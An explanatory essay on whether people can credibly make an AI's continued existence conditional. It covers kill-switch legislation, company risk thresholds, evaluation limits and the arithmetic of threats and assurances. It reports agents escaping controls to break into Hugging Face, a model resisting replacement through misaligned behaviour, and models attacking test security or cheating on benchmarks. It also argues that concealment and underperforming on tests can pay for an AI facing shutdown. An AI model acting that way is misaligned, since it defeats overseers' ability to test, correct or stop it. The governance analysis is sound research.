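# Can humans credibly set conditions for a more capable AI's continued existence?

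## What does it mean to let an AI exist on conditions?

Conditional tolerance is the practice of letting an artificial intelligence (AI) keep running only while it meets stated conditions, and ending it if it breaks them. The idea is part of AI governance, the study of how companies, states and international bodies might steer the development and use of AI. Someone sets a threshold of capability, conduct, computing power or risk past which an AI counts as too dangerous, and commits to shutting down any system that crosses it. A bill now before the U.S. Congress would give the Department of Homeland Security roughly this power. The subject is hard because people may have to enforce the condition against a system that outperforms them at some of the necessary tasks, such as finding flaws in software.

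### What there is to end

An AI model is a program that has learned from examples instead of following hand-written instructions. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey by over 100 experts, describes how data passes through layers of connected nodes and how an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections each time the model makes a mistake in training. These strengths are called weights. When training stops, the weights are a file of numbers, and anyone with the file and enough suitable chips can run the model. Each running copy is called an instance. A company can run thousands of instances from one set of weights, and stopping one doesn't affect the others.

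A powerful AI system has no single off switch because it runs across many servers, as Axios reported in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. Shutting it down is even harder if the developer has published the weights, because nobody can recall them. If the developer still controls the weights, people can "end" a model in at least four senses, which differ mostly in what is left afterwards.

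Throttling slows a model without stopping it. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the bill mentioned above, includes it in a graded list of measures. Under the bill, a company could reduce the model's output rate, users' access to it, or its computing power. For example, if a model started probing outside networks, the company could cut it to a tenth of its usual chips while staff read the logs.

Suspension stops a model temporarily. In the nearest real case, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, cut off its two newest models worldwide in June 2026 after a Commerce Department order, according to *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026).

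Retiring a model ends its regular use but keeps its weights. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to every paying subscriber, according to its *update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

Deletion destroys every copy of the weights. There seems to be no public case of a developer deleting a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) because of what it did. As a hypothetical example, a company that found its model had copied itself to outside servers might wipe the original file, the backups and every stray copy it could trace.

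Current practice tends to avoid deletion. Under the bill, a company that receives a shutdown order must preserve the weights. In its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. So when a legislator talks about killing an AI, this realistically means a shutdown that someone can later reverse. That threat is milder, but people are probably more willing to carry it out, since a mistaken shutdown does less harm if they can undo it.

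### From tripwires to conditions

The idea goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* listed ways to control an AI "smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) sorts them into two groups. Capability control limits what the AI can do. People can box it in by restricting its sensors, actuators and the information it gets; stunt it with inferior hardware or data; make it depend on a reward they control; or fit tripwires that shut it down automatically if it gets too dangerous. Motivation selection shapes the AI's goals, for example by programming in ethical principles or teaching it to stay within certain constraints.

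A tripwire, in Bostrom's sense, shuts an AI down automatically when triggered. It doesn't need the AI's cooperation, and the AI need not know it is there. Secrecy may even help, because an AI with full control of its own hardware could remove a tripwire it had found. Conditional tolerance adds a reward, because people announce the trigger and promise to let the AI keep running as long as it doesn't set off the tripwire. Unlike a tripwire alone, this depends on the AI's trust in people. Alfonseca and colleagues note that an AI under incentive control may not trust humans to deliver what they promised, or may worry that its operator will fail to notice that it has done its part.

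By 2024 "tripwire" was also used in pledges. A proposal published by the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, used it for the capability that triggers an "if-then commitment", in which a developer pledges to take a certain step if a model turns out to be able to do a certain thing. The proposal paired each tripwire with the hardest test anyone could in principle run for it, such as whether a model can walk an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a chemical or biological weapon. People have to read the test result and act on it, because nothing shuts down automatically, and the proposal explicitly left enforcement, transparency and accountability for others to work out. The AI Kill Switch Act would put government authority behind the response. It was still in committee in late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill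 Switch Bill* (2026).

Bostrom had in mind an AI that is ahead of people in nearly every field, whereas real systems are overtaking people one field at a time. Bengio and colleagues, working from evidence up to December 2025, found that leading systems matched or beat experts on standardised tests in subjects from law to graduate-level science, and reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions. In one competition an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The same generation of systems had trouble counting the objects in a picture, reasoning about physical space and recovering from basic errors in long tasks. Agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before, and with growth that fast the half-hour figure is best treated as a minimum. Physical work lags far behind.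 By Anthropic's count, robots can do three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, mostly in limited settings, but are cost-competitive for only 0.3% of them. Unfortunately, software security, on which any shutdown depends, looks like one of the fields where AI will pull ahead early. In the summer of 2026 agents built by OpenAI escaped their intended controls and together broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

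### A threat and a promise

Conditional tolerance combines a threat to end the AI if it crosses the threshold with a promise to let it continue if it stays below. Each is credible only when the AI has good reason to expect that people will carry it out. The economist Thomas Schelling made the general point in 1966 that "One more step and I shoot" deters nobody unless it comes with "And if you stop I won't." *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, by Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, builds a theory of coercion on that remark. A target that expects punishment whatever it does has little incentive to give way.

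Some simple arithmetic shows how much hangs on the promise. Suppose an AI acts so as to keep running, and let V be the value of continued operation. Crossing the threshold brings some gain G, perhaps because it lets the AI finish a task that the limit would block. Let p be the chance of shutdown if the AI crosses, and q the chance of shutdown if it does not. Staying below is the better course when

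(1 − q)V > (1 − p)V + G, which simplifies to (p − q)V > G.

Only the gap between p and q matters. If overseers end 90% of the systems that cross (p = 0.9) and 80% of those that comply (q = 0.8), the gap is 0.1, so crossing is worthwhile for any gain greater than a tenth of V. If they end only 50% of violators but just 5% of compliant systems, the gap is 0.45. The incentive to comply is then more than four times as large, even though violators are much less likely to be ended. When p equals q, a system has no reason to comply, however harsh the penalty.

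Words like "expect" and "reason" need not imply any inner life here, because the inequality applies to any system whose behaviour shifts with the consequences it predicts. The approach fails for an AI whose behaviour does not depend on its own continuation, because V is then zero and the threat has no effect.

Some evidence suggests that V is not always zero. In test scenarios described in Anthropic's preservation commitments, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement. It strongly preferred ethical means, but when the scenario left it no other option, it turned to what Anthropic calls "concerning misaligned behaviors". Anthropic gives this as one of its reasons for promising to keep the weights of released models. The scenarios were fictional, though, and the announcement includes no test of whether a model that knows about the promise behaves any better.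 The promise applies however the models behave, so it may well make retirement less threatening, but it does not reward compliance.

Commercial pressures also weaken the promise. Anthropic retires old models because the cost of serving them grows roughly in proportion to their number, so a model that follows every rule is still retired when its successor arrives. This makes q in the inequality high for reasons unrelated to the model's conduct.

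In *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of a book on coercion between states, Pauly calls the general difficulty the assurance dilemma. Whatever a coercer does to make its threat more believable tends to make its promise of restraint less believable. He finds three ways in which even a sincere coercer ends up punishing the target even if it complies, and all three apply easily to AI.

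- The coercer ties several demands to one punishment, so that giving way on one brings no relief. South Africa refused to sign the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1970s and 1980s because its leaders thought sanctions over apartheid would continue anyway. A model that faces shutdown for danger and retirement for age is in a similar position.
- Someone else can punish. A developer's promise to a model is worth little if a government can order the shutdown.
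- The coercer learns something from the concession and asks for more. This is probably the worst of the three for AI, because a model that shows its full ability in an evaluation (a test of what it can do or tends to do) may hand its overseers the very grounds for ending it. Honest compliance then raises q, and concealment, which means appearing weaker or more obedient under test than one is, starts to pay.

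In the nuclear cases Pauly studied, which also include Iraq, Libya and Iran, the assurance was more often the obstacle than the threat. Cebul and colleagues found a compatible pattern in a survey experiment about a hypothetical dispute between the United States and China. American respondents found a more powerful China's threats more believable and its assurances less believable, though a record of restraint made the assurances more believable. Neither body of evidence involves machines, and an AI may not reason as a cornered government does. If the pattern did carry over, the main doubt at first would be whether people would keep their promise to a weak AI, since they would hold all the power, but as the AI gained on them it would shift to whether they could carry out their threat.

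### What a credible condition requires

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complain that lawmakers want kill switches while leaving it unclear who pulls the trigger, what the switch shuts off and when using it is justified. The full list of what a condition needs is longer than that:

1. A stated threshold, precise enough for two people looking at the same facts to agree on whether an AI has crossed it.
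2. A way to detect the crossing, even if the AI conceals it.
3. Someone entitled to decide that the AI must stop.
4. The means to stop it, across every machine it runs on.
5. Proof that the stop is complete. The AI Kill Switch Act asks the company to confirm that it has carried out the order and the government to check by audit or inspection.
6. The will to go through with it, when the system may be earning billions or running a hospital's records.
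7. A reason for the AI to comply, which is where the promise comes in.

The first six all affect p, and their probabilities multiply. If each works nine times in ten, independently of the others, a violator faces shutdown only about 53% of the time. Detection also affects q, since false alarms lead to the shutdown of systems that followed the rules. Legislators have put most of their effort into the middle of the list. The bill names a decider (the Secretary of Homeland Security), requires the technical means and provides for the audit. No statute can determine whether a Secretary would be willing to give the order, and the bill does not address the AI's own reasons.

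### Who has to believe it

A condition has several audiences, and a threat that one of them believes may leave another unmoved.

The developer is the easiest party to threaten credibly. Under the bill, a company that defies an emergency order risks a fine of up to $20 million a day. The bill covers companies that earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year. For a company at that minimum, 25 days of the maximum fine would equal that year's revenue from the technology.

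Rival companies and states want to know whether the developer would shut down its own best model, because they will be reluctant to hold back if they suspect it would not. A laboratory in another country can learn very little about that from fines under American law, and it may have no way to check.

An AI can respond to a condition only if it has information about it, through its training data, its instructions or what it observes while running. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI introduced a rule that when an AI monitor flags an agent's reasoning as dangerous, staff must pause the agent's activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. This rule cannot deter an agent that has no information about it, although it may still stop the agent.

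It is also unclear which AI the condition is meant for. An instance usually ends with its task whatever anyone decides, so a promise to continue it means little. The weights can last for decades but do nothing until someone runs them. The most important audience may be a future model whose training data will include the record of what people did with its predecessors. The reputation for restraint that Cebul and colleagues describe would have to form among such models, if it forms at all, and so far the record consists of a few retirements and one published promise.

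## Can the threshold between tolerable and too dangerous be written down?

Companies and the European Union have already written thresholds for AI, so in one sense the answer is yes. But most of these thresholds mark the point at which a developer must take more care, which is lower than the point at which a model should no longer be allowed to exist. They also differ in what they measure, which can be a model's capability (what it could do), its conduct (what it has done), the computing power used to train it, or an estimate of risk (the probability of a harm multiplied by its size).

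| Threshold | What people measure | Who can see it | When it triggers | False alarm | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Performance in tests | The developer and any testers it admits | Before harm, if the tests come in time | The model could do the dangerous thing but wouldn't, or safeguards would stop it | The testers fail to bring out its full ability |
| Conduct | Actions in real use or in staged tests | Whoever holds the logs, and sometimes the victims | After at least one bad act | A user ordered the act, or it was a harmless error | A dangerous model has had no occasion to misbehave yet |
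| Computing power | Arithmetic operations in training | The developer and its data-centre supplier | Before training even starts | A big model with modest abilities | A small, efficient model with dangerous ones |
| Estimated risk | Probability times harm | Nobody directly, since analysts calculate it | Whenever the analysts do the sum | Gloomy assumptions | A route to disaster that nobody thought of |

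The threshold is usually based on capability, because people can test for it before anything goes wrong. Even so, the tests may give little warning. In a capture-the-flag exercise, where players break into practice systems, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). If a developer had set a limit at 50% and tested every six months, its models could have gone from far below the limit to far above it between two tests.

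A threshold based on conduct looks fairer, since the model has already done something dangerous. But someone has to be harmed first, unless the developer gives the model a chance to misbehave in a controlled test. OpenAI ran such a test after its agents broke into Hugging Face. It gave models the hardest tasks from a hacking evaluation and watched whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, while the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra is also much better at hacking. A capability threshold set between the two models would therefore stop Astra but not Sol, and a conduct threshold would do the reverse (assuming that Astra hadn't simply recognised the test).

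The choice between a conduct rule and a capability limit matters even more if the condition is supposed to influence the AI. A model can follow a rule about its conduct, but it can't choose to have learned less in training, so its only way to stay under a capability limit is to do badly on the tests on purpose.

People ultimately care about risk, but nobody can observe it. Suppose a model might cause a disaster that kills 5,000 people. If one analyst puts the yearly chance at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 10,000, the expected toll is 50 deaths a year on the first estimate and 0.5 on the second. The model would exceed a limit of five deaths a year on the first estimate but meet it on the second, and there are no past AI catastrophes that might show which analyst is right. Risk also depends on safeguards, so a model can cross the limit within a week even if its weights stay the same.

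### What the companies' levels require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. In each, OpenAI looks for a risk of "severe harm", meaning thousands of people dead or badly injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model reaches High, one of the framework's two levels, if it significantly increases an existing danger, for example by giving people with a basic technical background meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before releasing the model and suitable security while developing it.

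OpenAI defines the Critical level as "a qualitatively new threat vector for severe harm with no ready precedent". In biology, a model would reach this level if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, or carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without a human. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place during development as well, whether or not it plans a release. It is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

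The self-improvement category shows how hard it is to write a threshold that is both early and exact. OpenAI gives two alternative signs that a model has reached Critical. The first is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", which would come early, but two experts could easily disagree about whether a model qualified. The second is a model producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (for instance, four weeks instead of about twenty), sustained for several months. Anyone with the records could check this, but only after the acceleration had been running for months, and OpenAI labels it a lagging indicator.

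Anthropic's two levels for chemical and biological weapons also separate known dangers from new ones. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons, and CB-2 if it could help a more expert group towards novel ones. Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed protections against helping with known weapons, so in May 2025 it introduced filters that block dangerous answers and tightened security around the model's weights.

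Google DeepMind uses critical capability levels, which mark the points where a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without countermeasures. They cover weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and the automation of AI research. DeepMind sets its early-warning tests to trigger before a model reaches one of these levels, so that staff have time to respond. They respond, again, by securing the weights and adding safeguards to deployment.

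All these levels leave much to the judgment of whoever applies them. OpenAI fixes some test scores in advance as signs that a model may have reached a level, but the finding also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the company's leadership decides. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the site AI Lab Watch, called the 2025 version clearly better than the previous one but "underspecified". It objected that the sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". That seems right, because "sufficiently minimize" could mean a one-in-a-hundred chance of disaster or a one-in-a-million chance, and a company could comply with the text at either figure.

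### The case of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI first had to apply the Critical level in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it hadn't yet released. It designated Astra as Critical for cyber on 1 September, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the company released the model two days later.

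A model is Critical for cyber if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" with no human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI first tested Astra on ExploitBench, a benchmark for writing attacks on known flaws, and Astra scored 100%. Because Astra might have seen some answers in training, OpenAI then built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better on this test than Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it built one attack that took over a computer when the browser opened a file and another that gave an ordinary user full control of a hardened operating system.

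These examples are alarming, but someone could argue that a browser and an operating system are not "many" systems. OpenAI chose the cautious reading, which was fairly easy to do because the consequence was a set of safeguards. If meeting the threshold had required OpenAI to destroy its best product, the company would have had a strong reason to read "many" more strictly.

OpenAI put substantial safeguards on Astra. It trained the model to refuse forbidden cyber requests more reliably. In tests with prompts designed to get round this training, Astra refused 91.5% of such requests, against 59% for Sol, so roughly one in twelve still got past this layer. Classifiers, programs that sort text or actions into permitted and forbidden, check the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. OpenAI opened the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers first, with wider access for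 defenders to follow. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) adds that the monitoring can interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

Based on all this, OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". It had begun the inquiry because of the capability threshold, but it reached its conclusion by estimating the remaining risk. Astra was just as capable on 3 September as on 1 September. The Critical level was never meant to determine whether Astra should exist, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone considered ending Astra's existence.

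Even the halt is hard to find in the record. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and held back its larger runs for longer. It restarted the biggest of these on 28 August, four days before it formally placed Astra at Critical. OpenAI can fairly reply that it had new safety requirements in place by then, but outsiders have trouble judging that reply because the announcement lists protections without a general Critical standard to compare them with. In 2025 the company had expected to update its framework before any model reached this level. Constantin reported that it was rewriting the document by mid-August, but on 1 September the link in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still led to the April 2025 update.

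The first version of the framework had four levels. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, interpreted the top one, Critical, in his article *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* as the point where a developer stops training, ideally goes back to an earlier version of the model, or "if necessary" deletes it. That is much harsher than the second version, where OpenAI's listed response to Critical is a halt.

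OpenAI has since shown that it will hold a model back. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) gives the example of GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company withheld because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. A model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release. Without approval, it stays where it is. The review controls how far a new model spreads, but it doesn't determine what should happen to one that thousands of companies already use.

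### Counting computation

The EU's threshold is a single number. Under Article 51 of its AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. A common rule of thumb puts the total at

6 × (number of weights) × (number of tokens in the training data),

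where a token is a word or a piece of one. A model with 100 billion weights and 17 trillion tokens comes to 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 1.02 × 10^25, just over the line. A developer can do this sum before it has switched on a single chip, which no test of capability allows.

A developer whose model crosses the line must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer can argue that its model doesn't deserve the label, and the Commission can apply the label to a model below the line. The number therefore serves as a filter for deciding who gets a closer look. That closer look relies on descriptions of risk in words. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to show how it meets European and Californian rules, describes cyber risk in terms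 of enabling large and sophisticated attacks or lowering the barrier to them.

A threshold based on computation goes out of date because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Suppose the amount needed for a given ability halves every h years. A model that needs C₀ operations today will need C₀ × 2^(−t/h) after t years. If h is one, a model exactly on the EU's line in 2024 can be matched in 2027 by one that takes 1.25 × 10^24 operations, an eighth as many, and so falls below the line. Meanwhile, as chips get cheaper, more and more models of ordinary ability exceed it. The Commission can change the number as efficiency improves, but to keep up it would need a good estimate of h, which nobody can measure directly.

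The problem already exists. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes a member of the evaluation group METR who believes that gains in computing efficiency are a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. OpenAI noted in 2025 that advances in reasoning can produce new abilities with less training than before. Both points also count against international caps on training computation, which would rely on the same kind of measure.

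In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that developers should compare models by a different number, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token of text it hasn't seen. Lower perplexity means better predictions, and researchers usually quote its logarithm. On OpenAI's main test set, the logarithm was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for the model that began to produce striking new mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and the mathematical model's as uncertain as a choice among 2.1. Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit and on what progress they must make in monitoring before anyone goes past it.

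Unlike a count of operations, perplexity reflects gains in the efficiency of pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. But Pachocki names several problems with it. Laboratories test on different data. The measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, which makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity. Nobody knows the lowest value that real text allows, and near that floor a tiny improvement may bring a large jump in ability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) also points out that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code.

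His own account raises a deeper problem for drawing a line between tolerable and too dangerous. He writes that it was "not at all clear a priori" which abilities would appear at which values. He expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. A limit at 0.70 would therefore mark where people's experience ends. That's a sensible place to stop and investigate, but crossing it gives no grounds for ending a model.

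Eight days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that they want the first threshold to depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. That test is closer to the actual worry than any count of operations, because a model is harder to control when its overseers can't follow what it is doing. But a model could also cross the threshold without changing, if the people or tools monitoring it got worse. Altman and Brockman leave open how the limits would be enforced, and concede, in a passage that Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes, that interpreting the standards "will inevitably require some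 degree of judgment".

### Deciding in advance or at the time

The main reason to fix a threshold early is that people decide badly once the model exists. By then the developer has spent the money, customers are waiting, and one side of the argument stands to gain billions from any ambiguity. Rivals also need to know the terms beforehand. Anews reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its own pause in September as a reason for common standards, because a cautious company loses ground if nobody else is bound. Finally, a threshold can't deter an AI if the overseers invent it on the day, because the AI had no information about it beforehand.

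One reason to rely on judgment rather than a written threshold is that tests quickly stop being useful. A rule based on ExploitBench would have lost much of its meaning once OpenAI suspected that the answers had leaked into the training data. Pachocki argues more broadly that it would make little sense to run GPT-2 or GPT-3 on most modern tests, and that GPT-4 had largely exhausted the old ones. A precise threshold also gives developers a reason to build right up to it, or to shift their effort into whatever it leaves out. If the limit were on perplexity, a company could stop improving its pretraining and put all its effort into reasoning.

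Each side has a point about a different part of the decision. Nobody can list in 2026 all the evidence that will matter in 2028, but people can settle now who will weigh that evidence, who bears the burden of proof, and what happens if the AI is judged too dangerous. A statute such as the AI Kill Switch Act has to set its triggers this way, before anyone knows which model will meet them. Company frameworks tend to be specific about tests and vague about consequences, which is roughly the opposite of what a credible condition needs.

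The terms can also change. OpenAI's framework lets it lower the safeguards it requires if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, find that the change doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. This is defensible for a company in a competitive market, but it makes the condition depend on what rivals do. A firm can also withdraw a promise altogether, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause.

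### What a threshold for ending a model would need

It would need a standard of proof. Let P be the probability that a model really is too dangerous, L the harm that people avoid by acting against it if it is, and C the cost of acting against it if it isn't. Acting makes sense when

P × L > (1 − P) × C, which is the same as P > C / (C + L).

If L is 100 and C is 1 for extra monitoring, people should add the monitoring once P passes about 1%. If C is 50 for shutting the model down, they should wait until P reaches about 33%. "Cannot rule out" is therefore a reasonable standard for adding safeguards but a poor one for ending the model's existence. Keeping the weights lowers C, so the threshold for suspending a model could be lower than the threshold for deleting it.

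A written threshold would also need a point after which adding safeguards is no longer an acceptable response. Under present frameworks, a developer can always respond to a crossing by adding another layer of protection, and never has to admit that the layers have failed. A deadline would help, as would stopping the model by default unless someone renews its permission to run. OpenAI's safety reviews already apply a similar default by holding back a new model until it passes. The text would also have to define what is being ended. If a developer retrains a model that misbehaved, someone has to decide whether the result is the same model or a new one with a clean record.

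A rough draft of the threshold might require the developer to stop every instance of a model and seal its weights if two conditions are met. First, the model has tried to disable its monitoring or copy itself without permission, in real use or in an outside body's test. Second, the developer hasn't shown within 30 days that it has removed the behaviour. An outsider could apply this rule, and a model could comply with it. On the published results, it would have let GPT-6 Astra run and put GPT-5.6 Sol under suspicion. Those outcomes fit the two models' conduct better than their capability levels do.

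The draft is a rule about conduct, so it fails against a model whose first offence could leave people unable to respond, such as one that could copy itself beyond reach in a single attempt. People would then have to fall back on a capability limit, even though that is unfair to a model that has done nothing wrong, and set it low enough that they could still shut down any model that crossed it.

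## Can anyone tell whether an AI has crossed the threshold?

Testers can often show that a model has crossed a threshold, but showing that it hasn't is much harder. If a model breaks into a well-defended computer during a test, it clearly can do so. If it fails, the testers know only that it didn't succeed at that task, with those instructions and tools, in the time it had. The task may have been beyond its ability, or the model may have misread the instructions, needed better software around it, or held back.

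### What a test result supports

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its model could attack an electricity company without human help. The developer can't test this on a real company, so its staff build a practice network and connect the model to a scaffold, the software that lets a model type commands, read the results and try again. They run the test many times and count the successes.

Testers who conclude from a low score that a model is below the threshold have to assume that the practice network is no harder to attack than a real one, that the scaffold brought out everything the model can do, that the model was trying, and that nobody will later find a better way to use it. A high score is easier to trust, because they mainly have to check that the practice network wasn't unrealistically easy and that the model hadn't seen the answers.

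Even careful measurements of an AI's capability can change with the testing software. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task (in the time a skilled person needs) at which the model succeeds half the time. METR (2026) ran five models on the same tasks under two sets of testing software. The horizon of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 minutes under the old software to 78 under the new, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. Some of this is noise, but METR found a statistically significant difference for o3 and one other model. If the threshold were 90 minutes, o3 would have crossed it under the old software but not under the new.

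The choice of tasks can matter more. In the same update, METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, while its estimate for an early version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. GPT-5 would have been under a three-hour legal limit on the old tasks and over it on the new ones. METR also dropped 15 of the original tasks and revised 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring was faulty or models could easily game the task. These changes were sensible, but a law that bases its threshold on a test score has to specify the version of the test, and someone has to decide what happens to a model that was under the limit on the old version and is over it on the new one.

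### Where the measurements run out

To measure a model's ability, testers need some tasks that it can do and some that it can't. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours, but the plausible values ranged from 5 hours to 66. If the legal limit were 24 hours, nobody could tell from this result whether the model had crossed it.

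More long tasks would narrow the range, but METR had few of them. Its January collection contained 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those, and the human times for the other 26 were estimates. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of the 228 tasks were meant to take 16 hours or more.

GPT-5.6 Sol exposed another problem in June 2026. METR (2026) found that it cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

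| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR trusts |

The upper end of the middle row is more than five years of full-time work. METR didn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

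METR normally counts cheating as a failure because a model that cheats hasn't done the task. But a model that gets round a test has shown some skill, possibly the skill that a danger threshold is about. Leaving the attempts out avoids this argument, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks. Counting cheating as a failure is awkward when the aim is to end dangerous systems, because a model that breaks the rules gets a lower score and so looks safer.

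METR still concluded that Sol wasn't significantly ahead of the best existing models and didn't meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That was probably the right call, but it was an expert judgment based partly on evidence from the company with the most to lose from a different answer.

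METR has since raised its ceiling by adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The full title of METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026), citing The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, puts the horizon of the best recent models at about a working week.

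New tasks help only for a limited time. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, as METR estimated in January for models released since 2023, then in less than nine months models will outgrow a collection whose longest tasks are four times the present horizon. Long tasks are also slow to make, because timing a person on a month-long task takes a month. METR asked models to design new evaluations, but its staff found none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports.

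Some critics think the tests err in the other direction. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what models can do in real work. His best evidence comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which reports that the company's agents succeeded in October at an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and at 35% of those that would take four to eight. On METR's tasks, by contrast, a model succeeds half the time at a week's work.

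The figures come from different tasks and different definitions of success, and OpenAI's are self-reported. Still, a gap that large suggests that a benchmark time horizon is a poor measure of how much research an AI could take over. It may be a better measure of hacking ability, because attacks clearly succeed or fail, much like METR's self-contained tasks with answers that a program can check. Tests for a cyber capability threshold are therefore probably better than tests for an automated research threshold.

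Whether an AI has crossed a threshold can be a close call, as with Anthropic's threshold for automated research. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic set the threshold at the point where its AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then it plans to have better protection against theft and closer monitoring of its own AI development. In August 2026 it said it didn't believe it had reached the threshold and invited METR to check. METR spent 11 weeks inside the company, and its best guess was that progress was about twice as fast as a year before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

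So the best guess is right at the threshold. METR also guessed that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI. On a simple reading, AI alone raises the pace from 1 to about 1.8, just short of the threshold. But Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought, after reading the report and Anthropic's policy, that the company had already crossed it. METR had about the best conditions any outside tester has had, and the answer still depended on how one interpreted the threshold.

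### What a warning is worth

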